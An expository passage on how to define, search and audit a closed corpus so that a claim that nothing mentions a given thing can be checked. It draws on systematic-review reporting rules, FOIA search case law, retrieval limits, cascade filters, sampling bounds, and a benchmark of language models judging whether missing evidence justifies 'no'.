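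A corpus drawn only from MEDLINE would lack 65 of these references, including more than a third of those in one review. Adding CINAHL, which specialises in nursing, raises the share of references covered to 96%. MEDLINE's figure probably overstates its coverage, because all 26 reviews had searched MEDLINE and so were more likely to include what it holds. Google Scholar comes first in the table, but its capped results and changing algorithm make it a poor choice for a closed corpus.

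**Date of the search.** Without the date of the search, a reader cannot know which documents the searcher could have found. MEDLINE added more than 900,000 indexed records in the 2018 fiscal year alone, according to Rethlefsen and colleagues. They recommend that reviewers run the last search less than six months before publication and give its date. A review's year of publication is not a good substitute, because the searches may have taken place long before.

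A corpus has an earliest date as well as a latest one, and sometimes the database sets the earliest date without the searcher noticing. Patent examiners often look up a patent's "family", the related patents for the same invention in other countries. Under WIPO's guidelines, an examiner who finds no relatives in the INPADOC database should enter "NONE", which shows that somebody looked and found nothing, whereas a blank could also mean that nobody looked. But according to the guidelines, INPADOC has no family listings for documents published before 1968. "NONE" beside a patent from 1965 would therefore reflect the database's starting date and give no information about the patent's relatives.

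**Languages.** Limiting a corpus to English excludes research reported only in other languages, and the amount excluded depends on the field. Companies that test a drug in several countries have good reason to publish in English, because they want regulators and doctors everywhere to read the results. People who study something local, such as a region's wildlife or a town's history, may write mainly for readers nearby. *Values and challenges of participatory art in urban and community development* reviews a local subject of this kind, using articles from the past decade with an English full text, found through Web of Science and Scopus. An absence in that corpus would be very weak evidence about community art in Brazil or Japan.

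A language limit also affects some kinds of conclusion more than others. Suppose a review averages the results of thirty English-language trials of a treatment, and two more trials exist in Chinese. Adding those two might hardly change the average, so a reviewer could reasonably decide that the language limit did no harm. But if one of them is the only trial in children, the claim "nobody has tested this in children" is false. Evidence that reviews reach the same conclusions without papers in other languages would therefore not justify leaving those papers out of a search used to support a claim of absence.

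**Document types.** The review of community art also excluded books, conference proceedings, reports and other material outside peer-reviewed journals. Many art projects are probably described only in such material, for instance in a report to the council that paid for them. In medicine, the material usually missing is register entries and conference abstracts.

WIPO's *PCT Newsletter* reports that, from January 2026, the earlier disclosures that count against an invention in an international patent search include unwritten ones, such as talks. No corpus of documents covers all unwritten disclosures.

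Rethlefsen and colleagues advise against using a database's own labels to select document types. Limiting a search to randomised trials finds only the records that an indexer has labelled as randomised trials, and the label may take six months or more to appear. A corpus built this way on July 1 would lack many of that spring's trials, even if its stated end date was June 30.

**Full text or abstract only.** Suppose a trial of the drug enrolled 300 people, twelve of them under eighteen. The abstract might give only the average age, while a table on the fifth page lists the twelve. If the corpus holds only the abstract, "no document in the corpus mentions children" is true, but a reader who takes "document" to mean the whole paper will misunderstand it. The writer should therefore say how many documents are complete. Scanned pages cause a similar problem, because a program cannot search an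 image of a page for words until the image has been converted to text. WIPO announced that patent offices had begun to exchange the full text of applications in place of images.

**Access limits.** A search may return documents that the writer can't open because a journal charges for access or a link has failed. The review of community art excluded articles that were unavailable "electronically or through other means". That rule is legitimate, but the writer should report how many documents it removed. A reader can request the missing documents if the rule removed three out of 10,000, but if it removed 3,000, the corpus is closer to a sample of what one library pays for.

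**Inclusion rules.** Reviewers exclude documents both by setting limits in the database and by discarding records as they read through the results. Rethlefsen and colleagues quote a review that searched in all languages and then removed the non-English papers by hand, and they want readers to be able to see which method a reviewer used. Unlike a database limit, removing papers by hand leaves a list of the discarded papers, which somebody could translate later.

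Rules also need enough detail for two people to build the same corpus from the same search results. For example, a rule could include "every record whose title or abstract contains one of these five names for the drug" rather than "relevant studies of the drug", which people could interpret differently.

### Repeating the search, or keeping a copy

All these fields help a second person run the search again, but in practice this often fails, and even searches that looked complete on paper have caused trouble. Until 2021 or so, many medical reviewers followed the 2009 version of the general PRISMA guidelines, which required them to print the full search for only one database. Librarians who specialise in searching seem to help, but Rethlefsen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 64% of reviews with a librarian co-author had reproducible searches. That figure is rough because researchers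 have used different tests of reproducibility.

WIPO's guidelines allow a search report to look repeatable when it is only partly so. An examiner may not write "keywords searched" without naming any keywords, but if there are many, the examiner may write "Keywords: A, B, C, and similar terms". A reader can repeat the search for A, B and C but has to guess the similar terms, and a finding of absence may depend on those terms.

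Even a fully reported search can also give a different answer a year later. In one review that Rethlefsen and colleagues quote, the searchers had to revise their search between 2012 and 2015 because ERIC, an education database, had altered its search algorithm. Databases also edit old records, for example by adding index terms. Limiting a new search to records that existed on the original date excludes newer records but does not undo these edits. The number of records from each source is therefore worth reporting. If the original search returned 692 records and the repeat, with the same date limit, returns 2,000, either the published search contains an error or the database has changed a great deal.

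Keeping the records that the search returned is more reliable. Rethlefsen and colleagues treat this as optional for reviewers and point to a University of Michigan deposit that contains both the searches and the records. They recommend a permanent online archive because supplements on journal websites sometimes disappear. They also warn that abstracts are under copyright, so anyone who shares the records publicly should remove the abstracts.

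Saving a copy of the corpus should be required for an absence claim. A reader can check a positive finding by looking up the cited document, but can check an absence only by inspecting the whole corpus. If copyright prevents the writer from publishing the texts, the writer can publish a list of permanent identifiers, which still lets readers determine whether a particular paper was included. The writer can keep the texts for anyone with a right to inspect them.

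### Searching the live web

Nobody can state the boundaries of the live web. The UK patent office's list of titles includes "INTERNET", which it defines as "General Internet search". An examiner who puts that word on a search report discloses roughly which tool they used, but not what it covered.

A writer can report the query, search engine and date of a web search, and how many results somebody looked at. Rethlefsen and colleagues give an example from a review of physical training in the military. The reviewers recorded the address of Google's British site, the exact query and the date, and noted that they had checked the titles of the first 50 results. They wrote the date as "12/01/16", which means 12 January to a British reader and December 1 to an American one, so it is better to write out the month. Search engines may also tailor results to the user, and reviewers should say whether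 they took steps against this, such as using a browser's private mode.

Even with all these details, nobody can repeat the search exactly, because the index and the ranking will have changed. The details let a reader judge how thorough the search was, but they support only "our search returned nothing", the weakest of the four statements from the beginning. A stronger statement needs a defined set of documents, which these details don't provide.

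A searcher can create a closed corpus by saving every page that the search returned. Anyone with the files can then check the claim that "none of these 50 pages mentions a trial in children." The claim is modest, since a search engine chose the pages by a rule that nobody knows exactly. An AI assistant may send dozens of queries while answering one question and open only some of the pages it finds. Its log should therefore include every query and separate the pages it read from those it saw only as a title and two lines of text.

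### A corpus chosen to be empty

A boundary statement can be correct in every field and still describe a badly chosen corpus. Suppose the drug's manufacturer wants to avoid discussing the 2019 trial in forty children. It announces that it reviewed "all English-language articles on the drug in three cardiology journals from 2015 to 2018" and found no trial in children. The claim is true and anyone can check it, but the company picked journals that rarely deal with children and a period that ended before 2019.

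A narrow corpus is not suspicious in itself. Earlier, the assistant narrowed the doctor's question to what an official register covered completely. The manufacturer, by contrast, chose a part of the literature where a trial in children would not appear even if one existed.

FOIA lawsuits are a good source of tests for this, because an agency may prefer not to find an embarrassing record. Courts expect an agency to explain why no other record system was likely to contain the documents, and the Department of Justice's guide describes many searches that failed for lack of a good explanation:

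- In *Colgan v. DOJ* (2020), the FBI's own record identified a system that might hold the documents. The FBI neither searched it nor explained why not.
- In *Center for Biological Diversity v. EPA* (2017), the agency did not justify the dates at which it had cut off its search, or show that it had looked at text messages.
- In *American Oversight v. GSA* (2020), the agency combined every search term with an email address, which excluded all records that were not emails.
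- In *Summers v. DOJ* (1996), the requester wanted officials' "commitment calendars", and the search left out two of the most common terms for them.

A checker can ask the manufacturer the same questions about why it chose three journals, cardiology, and 2018. A good reason for a limit does not depend on what the sources outside it contain. If the drug came onto the market in 2015, that could be a good reason for a starting date, but it is hard to think of a good reason for a report written in 2026 to stop at 2018. The checker can also move the boundary a little and search again. If one more year of articles turns up a trial, the first search found none only because of where it stopped.

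Another test is to look for documents similar to the missing one, such as trials of other drugs in children. If the three journals published 200 such trials in those years, the absence of this drug is at least somewhat informative. If they published none, the manufacturer would have found nothing even if the drug had been tested in children. Documents in the corpus may also mention relevant material outside it. Courts give weight to such "positive indications of overlooked materials", and a 2018 article reporting that a trial in children is under way would be a strong one.

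It also helps to know when the writer chose the limits. The plan for the chemotherapy review was publicly registered on the Open Science Framework, a research archive, before the review was finished, and later changes were documented and justified. Registration makes it harder to shrink the corpus after an inconvenient paper appears, though someone can still plan a bad search or look at the results before registering.

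Courts are more lenient towards the searcher than a reader should be. They presume that an agency's declarations are in good faith, and a requester who only suspects that other documents exist will lose. Requesters have no right to dictate the search terms, although the agency should be ready to explain why it rejected reasonable ones. But a judge reads these declarations, and officials who lie in them can be prosecuted for perjury. A company that issues a report usually faces neither risk, and an AI system that answers a question faces no such risk, so their readers have less reason to assume that whoever drew the boundary did so fairly.

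### A full statement for the doctor's question

Here is a boundary statement that the assistant could attach to its answer about the drug. All the details are invented, including the record counts given for real databases.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does any document report a trial of the drug in people under 18? |
| Sources and platforms | MEDLINE on Ovid (6,480 records); Embase on Embase.com (5,210); ClinicalTrials.gov, through its own website (1,150); assessment reports on the European Medicines Agency's website (160) |
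| Date of search | July 2, 2026, for all four sources |
| Search terms | Five names for the drug, in the title, abstract or index terms; no terms for children or for trials; exact searches in an attached file |
| Dates of documents | January 1, 2015, to June 30, 2026, because the doctor asked for recent evidence |
| Language | English only, because nobody on the team could check a translation; screeners removed 310 papers in other languages by hand, and a list of them is attached |
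| Document types | 8,740 journal articles and conference abstracts, 1,110 register entries, 150 regulators' reports |
| Text | Full text for 6,900 of the articles; abstract only for 1,840; complete text for all register entries and regulators' reports |
| Access | Of the 1,840 abstracts, 1,100 are conference abstracts with no longer version and 740 belong to papers behind a paywall |
| Other exclusions | 2,640 duplicates; 50 register entries and reports with dates outside the period |
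| Known gaps | Trials that appear only in other registers, in other languages, in books or in companies' private files |
| Frozen copy | A public list of 10,000 identifiers; saved texts at the hospital, open to inspection; a checksum (a short code that changes if anybody alters a file) for each text |

The four sources returned 13,000 records. Removing 2,640 duplicates, 310 papers in other languages and 50 items with the wrong dates leaves 10,000, so the numbers add up, which is a useful check. The search terms are deliberately broad. If the assistant had built the corpus with the word "children", it might have missed a paper on "adolescents", and reading every document in the corpus later could not have uncovered the missing paper.

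The doctor's colleague can now look up the 2019 paper on the list and see whether the corpus contains its full text or only its abstract. If it is one of the 740 papers behind a paywall and its abstract does not give the patients' ages, the claim about the corpus is still true, but the doctor knows which 740 papers to request from a library.

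## Establishing that nothing in the corpus mentions the thing

Suppose the assistant has frozen its 10,000 documents and a search for a trial in children has returned nothing. The surest way to establish statement 2, that no document in the corpus mentions such a trial, is for someone to read everything. At five minutes a document, that would take about 830 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work, so the assistant will probably leave most of the reading to software. How well an empty result supports the claim then depends on how likely the software was to find a mention if there was one.

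### What counts as a mention

The assistant should define "mention" before it searches. If it waits until it has seen the doubtful cases, it can easily decide them in favour of the answer it already has. The rule so far is that a document mentions the trial if it reports the trial as something that happened. The table applies this rule to invented passages about the drug, counting anyone under 18 as a child.

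| Passage | A mention? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Adolescents received 5 mg a day." | Yes | Synonym |
| "We treated forty patients aged 8 to 15." | Yes | Paraphrase, with no word for "child" |
| A table of 300 trial patients lists twelve under 18 | Yes | The document implies it |
| "An earlier paediatric trial found no benefit." | Yes | A second-hand report is still a report |
| "The trial took place at Great Ormond Street." | Possibly | Only a reader who knows that this is a children's hospital would infer it |
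| "Nobody has tested the drug in children." | No | Denial |
| "A trial in children will begin next year." | No | Plan |

Implied mentions are the hardest to judge, because a reader with enough background knowledge can find almost anything implied. A workable rule is to count an implication only if a reader could draw it from the document alone, and to list the rest as possible mentions. The writer should also list denials and plans. In everyday English, a document that denies that a trial took place does mention the trial, so the writer should publish the claim with the rule for what counts as a mention.

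### Searching for exact strings

A computer can settle whether a string of characters occurs in a corpus. A program can scan every file in a corpus of 10,000 documents, but larger collections need an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one for corpora of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. All the places where "paediatric trial" occurs are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. A trillion positions take about 40 halvings. If the string is missing from its place in the sorted list, it occurs nowhere in the corpus.

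*OLMoTrace* (2025) applies the method to AI training data. It searches all of the several trillion tokens a model learned from for word-for-word matches with the model's answer, which takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

An empty result from a complete index proves only that the exact string is absent. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a more compact index, warns that its case-sensitive matching may miss passages with small textual differences. Larger differences make a source even harder to find. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in pieces of computer code and asked OLMoTrace to find the originals. The new names broke long matches into short fragments that many files share, so the true source often no longer ranked first. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool for searching trillion-token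 corpora that tolerates inserted and deleted words and accepts words of similar meaning. It can find more passages, but it will still miss a sufficiently different paraphrase.

The assistant could search for thirty strings, such as "child", "paediatric", "pediatric", "adolescent" and "under 18". If it finds none, it has proved only that the documents don't contain those thirty strings, which a checker with the frozen copy can confirm in seconds. A document could still mention children in other words. For example, "forty patients aged 8 to 15" contains none of the five strings above. A search for "aged" followed by a number would catch that phrase but would miss a table with a column headed "Age (years)".

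### Ranked search

Most search tools rank documents instead of matching strings. Many use an embedding model, which turns each document and query into a vector, a list of numbers. The tool returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's, say the top 100. It returns 100 whether or not any of them is relevant, so "we found nothing" means only that the assistant read those 100 and saw no mention of the thing.

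An assistant that searches 10,000 ranked documents for mentions of a trial, but reads only the top 100, learns nothing certain about the other 9,900. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two cases with the same ranking and the same top 100 documents. In the first, none of the other documents mentions a trial, and in the second all of them do. The assistant sees the same thing in both cases, so any method that relies only on the top 100 and is valid in both must allow for 9,900 missed mentions. The argument assumes nothing about the quality of the ranking. Somebody who knows from tests that a tool nearly always puts relevant documents near the top can say more, but must rely on those tests as evidence.

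The results of such tests are not very encouraging. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) reports how many relevant documents a ranking model placed near the top in four difficult search tasks. In the mathematics task, 41% were in the top 100 and 87% in the top 1,000. For a task on Congress, the figures were 31% and 51%. Many search systems use a second model to reorder the top 100, but that model cannot bring in a document that the first one ranked 600th.

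There is also a geometrical limit on what a single vector per document can do. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many numbers each vector needs if every possible set of k documents is to come top for some query, with a clear gap in score between those k and the rest. Each set needs its own query vector, and the gap forces these vectors to keep a certain distance from each other. Only so many points at that distance fit into a space of d dimensions. For n documents and a gap of 2γ, this gives:

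number of sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

With 10,000 documents and a gap of 0.2, the number of dimensions, d, must be at least 233 for sets of 100 documents and 1,354 for sets of 1,000. Search engines for the whole web mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions. For a single document the bound is only 4, so it does not prevent a lone report of a children's trial from ranking first. The bound matters more to someone who wants a complete list.

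Real models do much worse than the bound requires. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The embedding models they tested struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in the top 100. BM25, an older method that ranks by shared keywords, was nearly perfect, but its score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms in a small version of the test. They designed the test to be hard for embeddings, so it probably exaggerates how often ordinary searches fail. But Spitz (2026), who compared 33 systems in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, still describes this limit as a basic weakness of most modern retrievers and adds that they are sensitive to how a user words the query.

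### Reading every document with a model

Weller and colleagues gave all 46 documents in the small version of the test to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered all 1,000 queries correctly. A model that reads the full text can recognise "aged 8 to 15" as a description of children, and it won't miss a document merely because a search ranked it low.

Database researchers call this kind of reading a semantic filter. The user writes a condition in plain language, and the system returns the documents that meet it. The standard method in LOTUS, the system presented in *Semantic Operators* (2024), is to ask the model about each document separately, because models handle long inputs less well. Filtering 10,000 documents therefore takes 10,000 model calls.

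To save money, LOTUS and its successors use a cascade of two models. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, compare four such systems, which broadly work like this:

1. A cheap model or other shortcut gives every document a score for how likely it is to meet the condition.
2. The expensive model judges a small sample of the documents.
3. From this sample the system chooses two cut-offs. It accepts documents above the upper one and rejects those below the lower one.
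4. The expensive model judges the documents in between.

*Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) criticises LOTUS and a rival, BARGAIN, because both still run the cheap model over every document, so the number of model calls grows with the corpus. That coverage is an advantage for an absence claim, since at least one model has processed every document.

These systems can offer a guarantee such as "with 95% probability, we find at least 95% of the matching documents". The guarantee depends on how the system chooses its cut-offs. LOTUS uses a statistical approximation that is accurate only for large samples. BARGAIN, introduced in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025), uses a betting game instead. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, document by document, that a cut-off meets the target. If the cut-off falls short, the money has at most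 a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however small the sample. The program can therefore accept a cut-off once it has 20 units.

Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, tested such guarantees on 42 benchmarks, with a target of 95% and an allowed failure rate of 5%. LOTUS missed the target significantly more often than allowed on 90.5% of the benchmarks, and by more than 76 percentage points in the worst case. They found no such violations for an extended version of BARGAIN or for their own system.

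Even a sound guarantee is poorly suited to absence claims, for three reasons. The first is that it covers only agreement with the expensive model, not with the truth. If that model misses ages in tables, a cascade that always agrees with it will miss them too. *CascadeFilter* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of error and measures its main results against the true answers.

The target may also be the wrong one. Hou and colleagues set a target accuracy for the systems they compared, where accuracy is the share of all documents judged correctly. If one document in 10,000 mentions a trial, a filter that returns "no" for every document is 99.99% accurate but misses every mention.

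Recall is a better target, but a sample can hardly measure it when mentions are rare. If the expensive model judges 400 documents at random and the corpus contains one mention, there is a 96% chance that the sample does not include it. Zeighami and colleagues prove that when relevant documents are scarce, a broad class of methods can't guarantee high recall on every dataset without flagging many irrelevant ones. On a set of 50,000 images with about one relevant image in a thousand, the strict version of BARGAIN met a 90% recall target by returning nearly the whole collection. Relaxing the guarantee raised the share of relevant images among those returned from 0.1% to 97.8%. But the relaxed version may ignore relevant items that are thinly scattered among low-scoring ones, such as a single mention in an unexpected place.

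For a corpus of 10,000 documents, then, the assistant should probably skip the cascade and run the best model it can afford on everything.

### What the miss rate allows

Suppose the model recognises 95% of the documents that mention a trial in children. If the corpus contains one such document, the model misses it 5% of the time. If it contains three, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is:

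0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or about 0.01%

The misses may well not be independent. Three papers from the same research group might all give the patients' ages only in a table, and a model that misreads one such table is likely to misread the others. In the worst case, the model either finds all three or misses all three, so the chance of missing all of them is still 5%. The true figure lies between that and the figure for independent misses.

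A second reading can catch mentions the first missed, but it helps less when both readings make the same mistakes. If two models each miss 5% of mentions independently, both will miss only 0.25%. Two runs of one model with the same instructions will share many of their mistakes, so it is better to use a different model and reword the question.

The model will also flag some documents that mention no such trial, such as those that say there was none. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it flags about 50 of the 10,000, which a person can read in about four hours, so it makes sense to tell the model to flag anything doubtful. It might then miss fewer mentions, and even a false-alarm rate of 2% would mean only 200 documents, or about 17 hours of reading.

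Splitting long papers into passages changes these numbers. With twenty passages per document, the model makes 200,000 judgements, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per passage produces 1,000 false alarms. Splitting can also hide a mention if the drug's name is in one passage and the patients' ages are in another.

If the person reading the flagged documents finds no mention, the assistant can say that its procedure would have caught a lone mention about 95% of the time. The probability that the corpus contains no mention is a separate quantity, because it also depends on how likely a mention was to begin with. The assistant still has to show where the 95% figure comes from.

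### Random samples and the rule of three

An obvious way to check is to draw documents at random and read them by hand. Suppose a share p of the corpus mentions a trial. The chance that n randomly chosen documents include no mention is (1 − p)ⁿ, or very slightly less, because nobody draws the same document twice. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

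(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a sample of n contains no cases, one can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n.

A sample of 300 documents without a mention therefore puts the rate at no more than about 1%. In a corpus of 10,000, up to about 100 documents could still mention a trial in children, and the doctor's colleague needs only one. The next table uses a formula from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's paper to give the random sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one mention.

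| Mentions in the corpus | Sample needed from 10,000 documents |
|---|---|
| 100 | 296 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 3 | 6,316 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Sampling alone can't support a claim that no document in a corpus mentions the thing, because ruling out a single mention with 95% confidence requires reading 95% of the corpus. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no method of choosing what to read next avoids this. Suppose an auditor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly certifying that there is no mention, and a 5% risk of failing to certify this when it is true. When there is no mention, the auditor must still read at least 90% of the documents on average. The proof covers methods that must work wherever the mention is. A model's scores can reduce the reading, but only if the auditor trusts that mentions get high scores.

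The rule of three also assumes that the reader recognises every mention in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* discusses drug studies in which researchers saw no harmful effects, and recommends first asking how thoroughly they looked. If the reader can be relied on to notice only 90% of mentions, the bound must be divided by 0.9, which raises 1% to 1.1%.

### The elusion test

Lawyers use random samples to check whether their software has missed relevant documents. In a large American lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of emails for those relevant to the case. Software picks out the likely ones, people read them, and the rest go unread. The share of unread documents that are relevant is called elusion, and an elusion test estimates it from a random sample of them. One strict version, called "accept on zero", lets the review stop only if the sample contains no relevant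 documents.

The test is easy to misuse. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes how a team that fails the test often uses the sample to train the software further, continues the review, and draws a new sample, repeating this until a sample passes. Suppose 1% of the unread pile is relevant and each sample contains 300 documents. A single test passes by luck about 5% of the time, but if the rate stays at 1%, at least one of ten tests passes about 40% of the time. A report that mentions only the last test is therefore misleading.

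A large sample can also seem more conclusive than it is. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. But even if a sample of that size from a pile of a million contains no relevant documents, the pile could still contain about 1,250. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for quoting such margins of error as though they applied to recall, which this kind of sample estimates much less precisely.

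Legal teams can often accept a search that misses some relevant text. In one of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's examples, software sets aside 70,000 of 100,000 sentences as irrelevant, and an auditor reads 300 of the 70,000 without finding a relevant one. Up to 853 relevant sentences may still remain among the 70,000. A second sample indicates that the software found at least 4,983 relevant sentences, so its recall is at least 85%. That may be good enough for a lawsuit, but it can't support a claim of absence, because the software may have missed as many as 853 relevant sentences.

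The assistant can still use an elusion test to look for gross failures. If its model flagged 50 documents and rejected 9,950, a person can read a random sample of 300 rejected documents. If the model applied the wrong criterion and rejected 500 documents that mention the thing, the sample will almost certainly include some of them, but if it rejected just one, the sample has only a 3% chance of including it.

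### Planted documents

To measure how often the model misses a mention, the assistant needs documents that it knows contain one. The corpus may have none, but the assistant can have some planted. For example, someone adds 60 documents that mention a trial of the drug in children, the model reads them along with the rest, and the assistant counts how many of the 60 the model flags. If the model flags them all, the miss rate is at most 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If it misses one, the bound rises to about 7.7%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 planted documents and no misses.

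This calculation is valid only if the planted documents resemble the real mentions the corpus might contain. Planting sixty papers with "children" in the title would make almost any model look good. A less obvious version of this mistake, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, is to test a filter on relevant documents that the filter itself found, since those are by definition the ones it can find.

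A better source is real papers on trials of similar drugs in children, with the drug names changed. Someone should choose them without using the assistant's search terms and include papers that are easy to miss, such as those that give ages only in a table or mention an earlier trial in passing. If the 60 consist of ten each of six kinds, the overall bound of 5% holds only when real mentions come in roughly the same mixture. For any one kind, finding all ten shows only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

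The assistant can also test how much wording matters by having a program write several paraphrases of each planted document and counting the document as a failure if the model misses any of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a bound for this test as well, but it covers only the kind of paraphrase the program produces.

If the model misses four of the 60 planted documents and the assistant rewrites the model's instructions until it finds all 60, the result shows only how well the instructions fit those documents. The assistant needs new ones for the final test. It also has to remove every planted document, or the frozen corpus will contain reports of trials that never took place.

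### Checking someone else's claim

A checker who has the frozen copy and the definition of a mention can reuse all these procedures, at very different costs.

| Procedure | What an empty result supports | How a checker can reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | Proof that the strings do not occur | Run it again in seconds and add other strings |
| Ranked search | No mention among the documents read | Try new queries in search of a counterexample |
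| Model reads everything | No mention, subject to the model's miss rate | Run a different model and read the documents on which the two disagree |
| Random sample | A limit on how common mentions are | Draw a new sample from the rejected documents |
| Planted documents | A limit on the miss rate | Plant a new set that the writer has not seen |

The writer can make the third check much cheaper by publishing the model's verdict on each of the 10,000 documents, with the passage it relied on where it flagged one. (AI agents that choose their own searches often leave no such record.)

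The cheapest check may be to pay a rival to find a counterexample. The rival needs to find only one document, while the writer had to account for all 10,000. The rival can search by any means, including guesswork. Ranked search can't prove an absence, but it works well for finding a counterexample. The rival might search for children's hospitals, for doses per kilogram of body weight, or for authors who usually study children. If the rival produces a document, anyone can settle the matter in minutes by comparing it with the definition. The doctor can agree to pay only for a valid counterexample, so the check costs nothing if the claim is true.

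An unclaimed fee is evidence of absence only to the extent that somebody tried to claim it. A rival who expects to find nothing may not look for long, so it may be better to pay for a day's work and add a bonus for success. The doctor can also measure the rival's skill by leaving a few planted documents in the rival's copy. If the rival would find 80% of the mentions that the model missed, the chance that a lone mention escapes both falls from 5% to 1%. The rival must be good at finding documents the model overlooks to achieve this, so someone who runs the same model again is not worth the fee.

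## How language models answer when evidence is missing

A busy doctor is more likely to ask an AI system than to plant documents or hire a rival. The system runs a few searches, looks at some of the results and answers "no" or "I couldn't find any". Whether that answer is justified depends on how the model treats missing evidence and on what its search tools return. In 2026, several research groups tested both. They found models that answered "no" too easily, models that failed to answer "no" when they should have, and tools that made the right answer almost impossible to work out.

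### Complete lists and partial lists

Suppose someone asks a model whether any paper at MLConf 2024, an invented conference, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and supplies a list of titles without that phrase. The right answer is "no" if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search. The answer is also "unknown" if the list is a complete index of only the main track, because the paper could have been in another track. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark, CROWN-QA, from questions of this kind.

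Their rule compares two scopes. S(q) is the query scope, and S(E) is the range of things that the evidence covers. If the evidence contains no sign of the thing, then:

"no" is justified if and only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

This is the logic of complete queries again, but here the model has to work out both scopes from ordinary English.

The synthetic part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs of items. Both items in a pair have the same question and listed facts. They differ only in how they describe the evidence's coverage, so the correct answer is "no" for one and "unknown" for the other. A model that always gives the same answer gets half the items right, but never both items in a pair.

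The researchers tested three fairly small models. Each cell in the table gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate, in percent.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule stated | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
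| Rule, with "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |

When asked a plain question, Gemma answered "no" to about three quarters of the items that called for "unknown". Stating the rule helped, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped further. The models then got between 68% and 80% of the pairs right, compared with between 23% and 48% with the plain question. But much of the apparent improvement under other instructions came from reducing one error while increasing the other. When Qwen was asked to take a second look, its over-closure fell from 26.9% to 8.8%, but its under-closure rose from 13.2% to 42.3%. The same instruction made Gemma say "no" more often.

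The models did worst when the evidence was partial but the item only implied this. Some items state the coverage outright ("this is the complete list") or paraphrase it ("the official registry of all" such things). Others convey it only through the kind of source. In one pair, three titles come from either "the master index for the MLConf 2025 proceedings" or "the highlights digest" for the same proceedings. A highlights digest leaves things out, so the answer for that version should change to "unknown".

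With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got at least 94.9% of the complete-and-partial pairs right when the items stated or paraphrased the coverage. When only the kind of source indicated the coverage, Qwen got 8.7% of the pairs right, Haiku 15.1% and Gemma 6.4%. They usually answered "no" to both items. With the plain question, Gemma never answered "unknown" for a digest, activity feed, bulletin or briefing summary.

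Some of the labels, which come from the program that generated the items and not from human judges, could be disputed. "The master index lists these paper titles" does not quite rule out other titles in the index. But a reader that strict would answer "unknown" to both items, which is the opposite of what the models did.

The models made fewer mistakes when the evidence, like the main-track index, was complete but for too narrow a scope. With the plain question, Haiku got 69.0% of those pairs right, compared with 26.1% of the pairs that contrasted a complete source with a partial one. The researchers also had the models state the query scope, the coverage of the evidence and a verdict. For all three models, the first mistake in a wrong response was most often in describing the evidence rather than in applying the rule.

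The other part of CROWN-QA has 1,599 items made from real documents, in 533 sets of three. For some sets, the researchers took titles from two collections of conference papers and asked whether either collection had a title containing a certain phrase. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers.

| Model and instructions | Every title from both collections ("no") | Every title from one collection ("unknown") | Some titles from both ("unknown") |
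|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rule | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Haiku, rule | 99.2 | 32.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemma, rule | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7 | 99.6 | 66.5 |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100.0 | 98.1 | 27.8 |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100.0 | 93.6 | 3.4 |

When given only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to everything and Gemma answered "no" to almost everything, so neither distinguished between the lists. With reasoning, all three models detected when a collection was missing, but Haiku and Gemma still treated a selection of titles as the whole collection.

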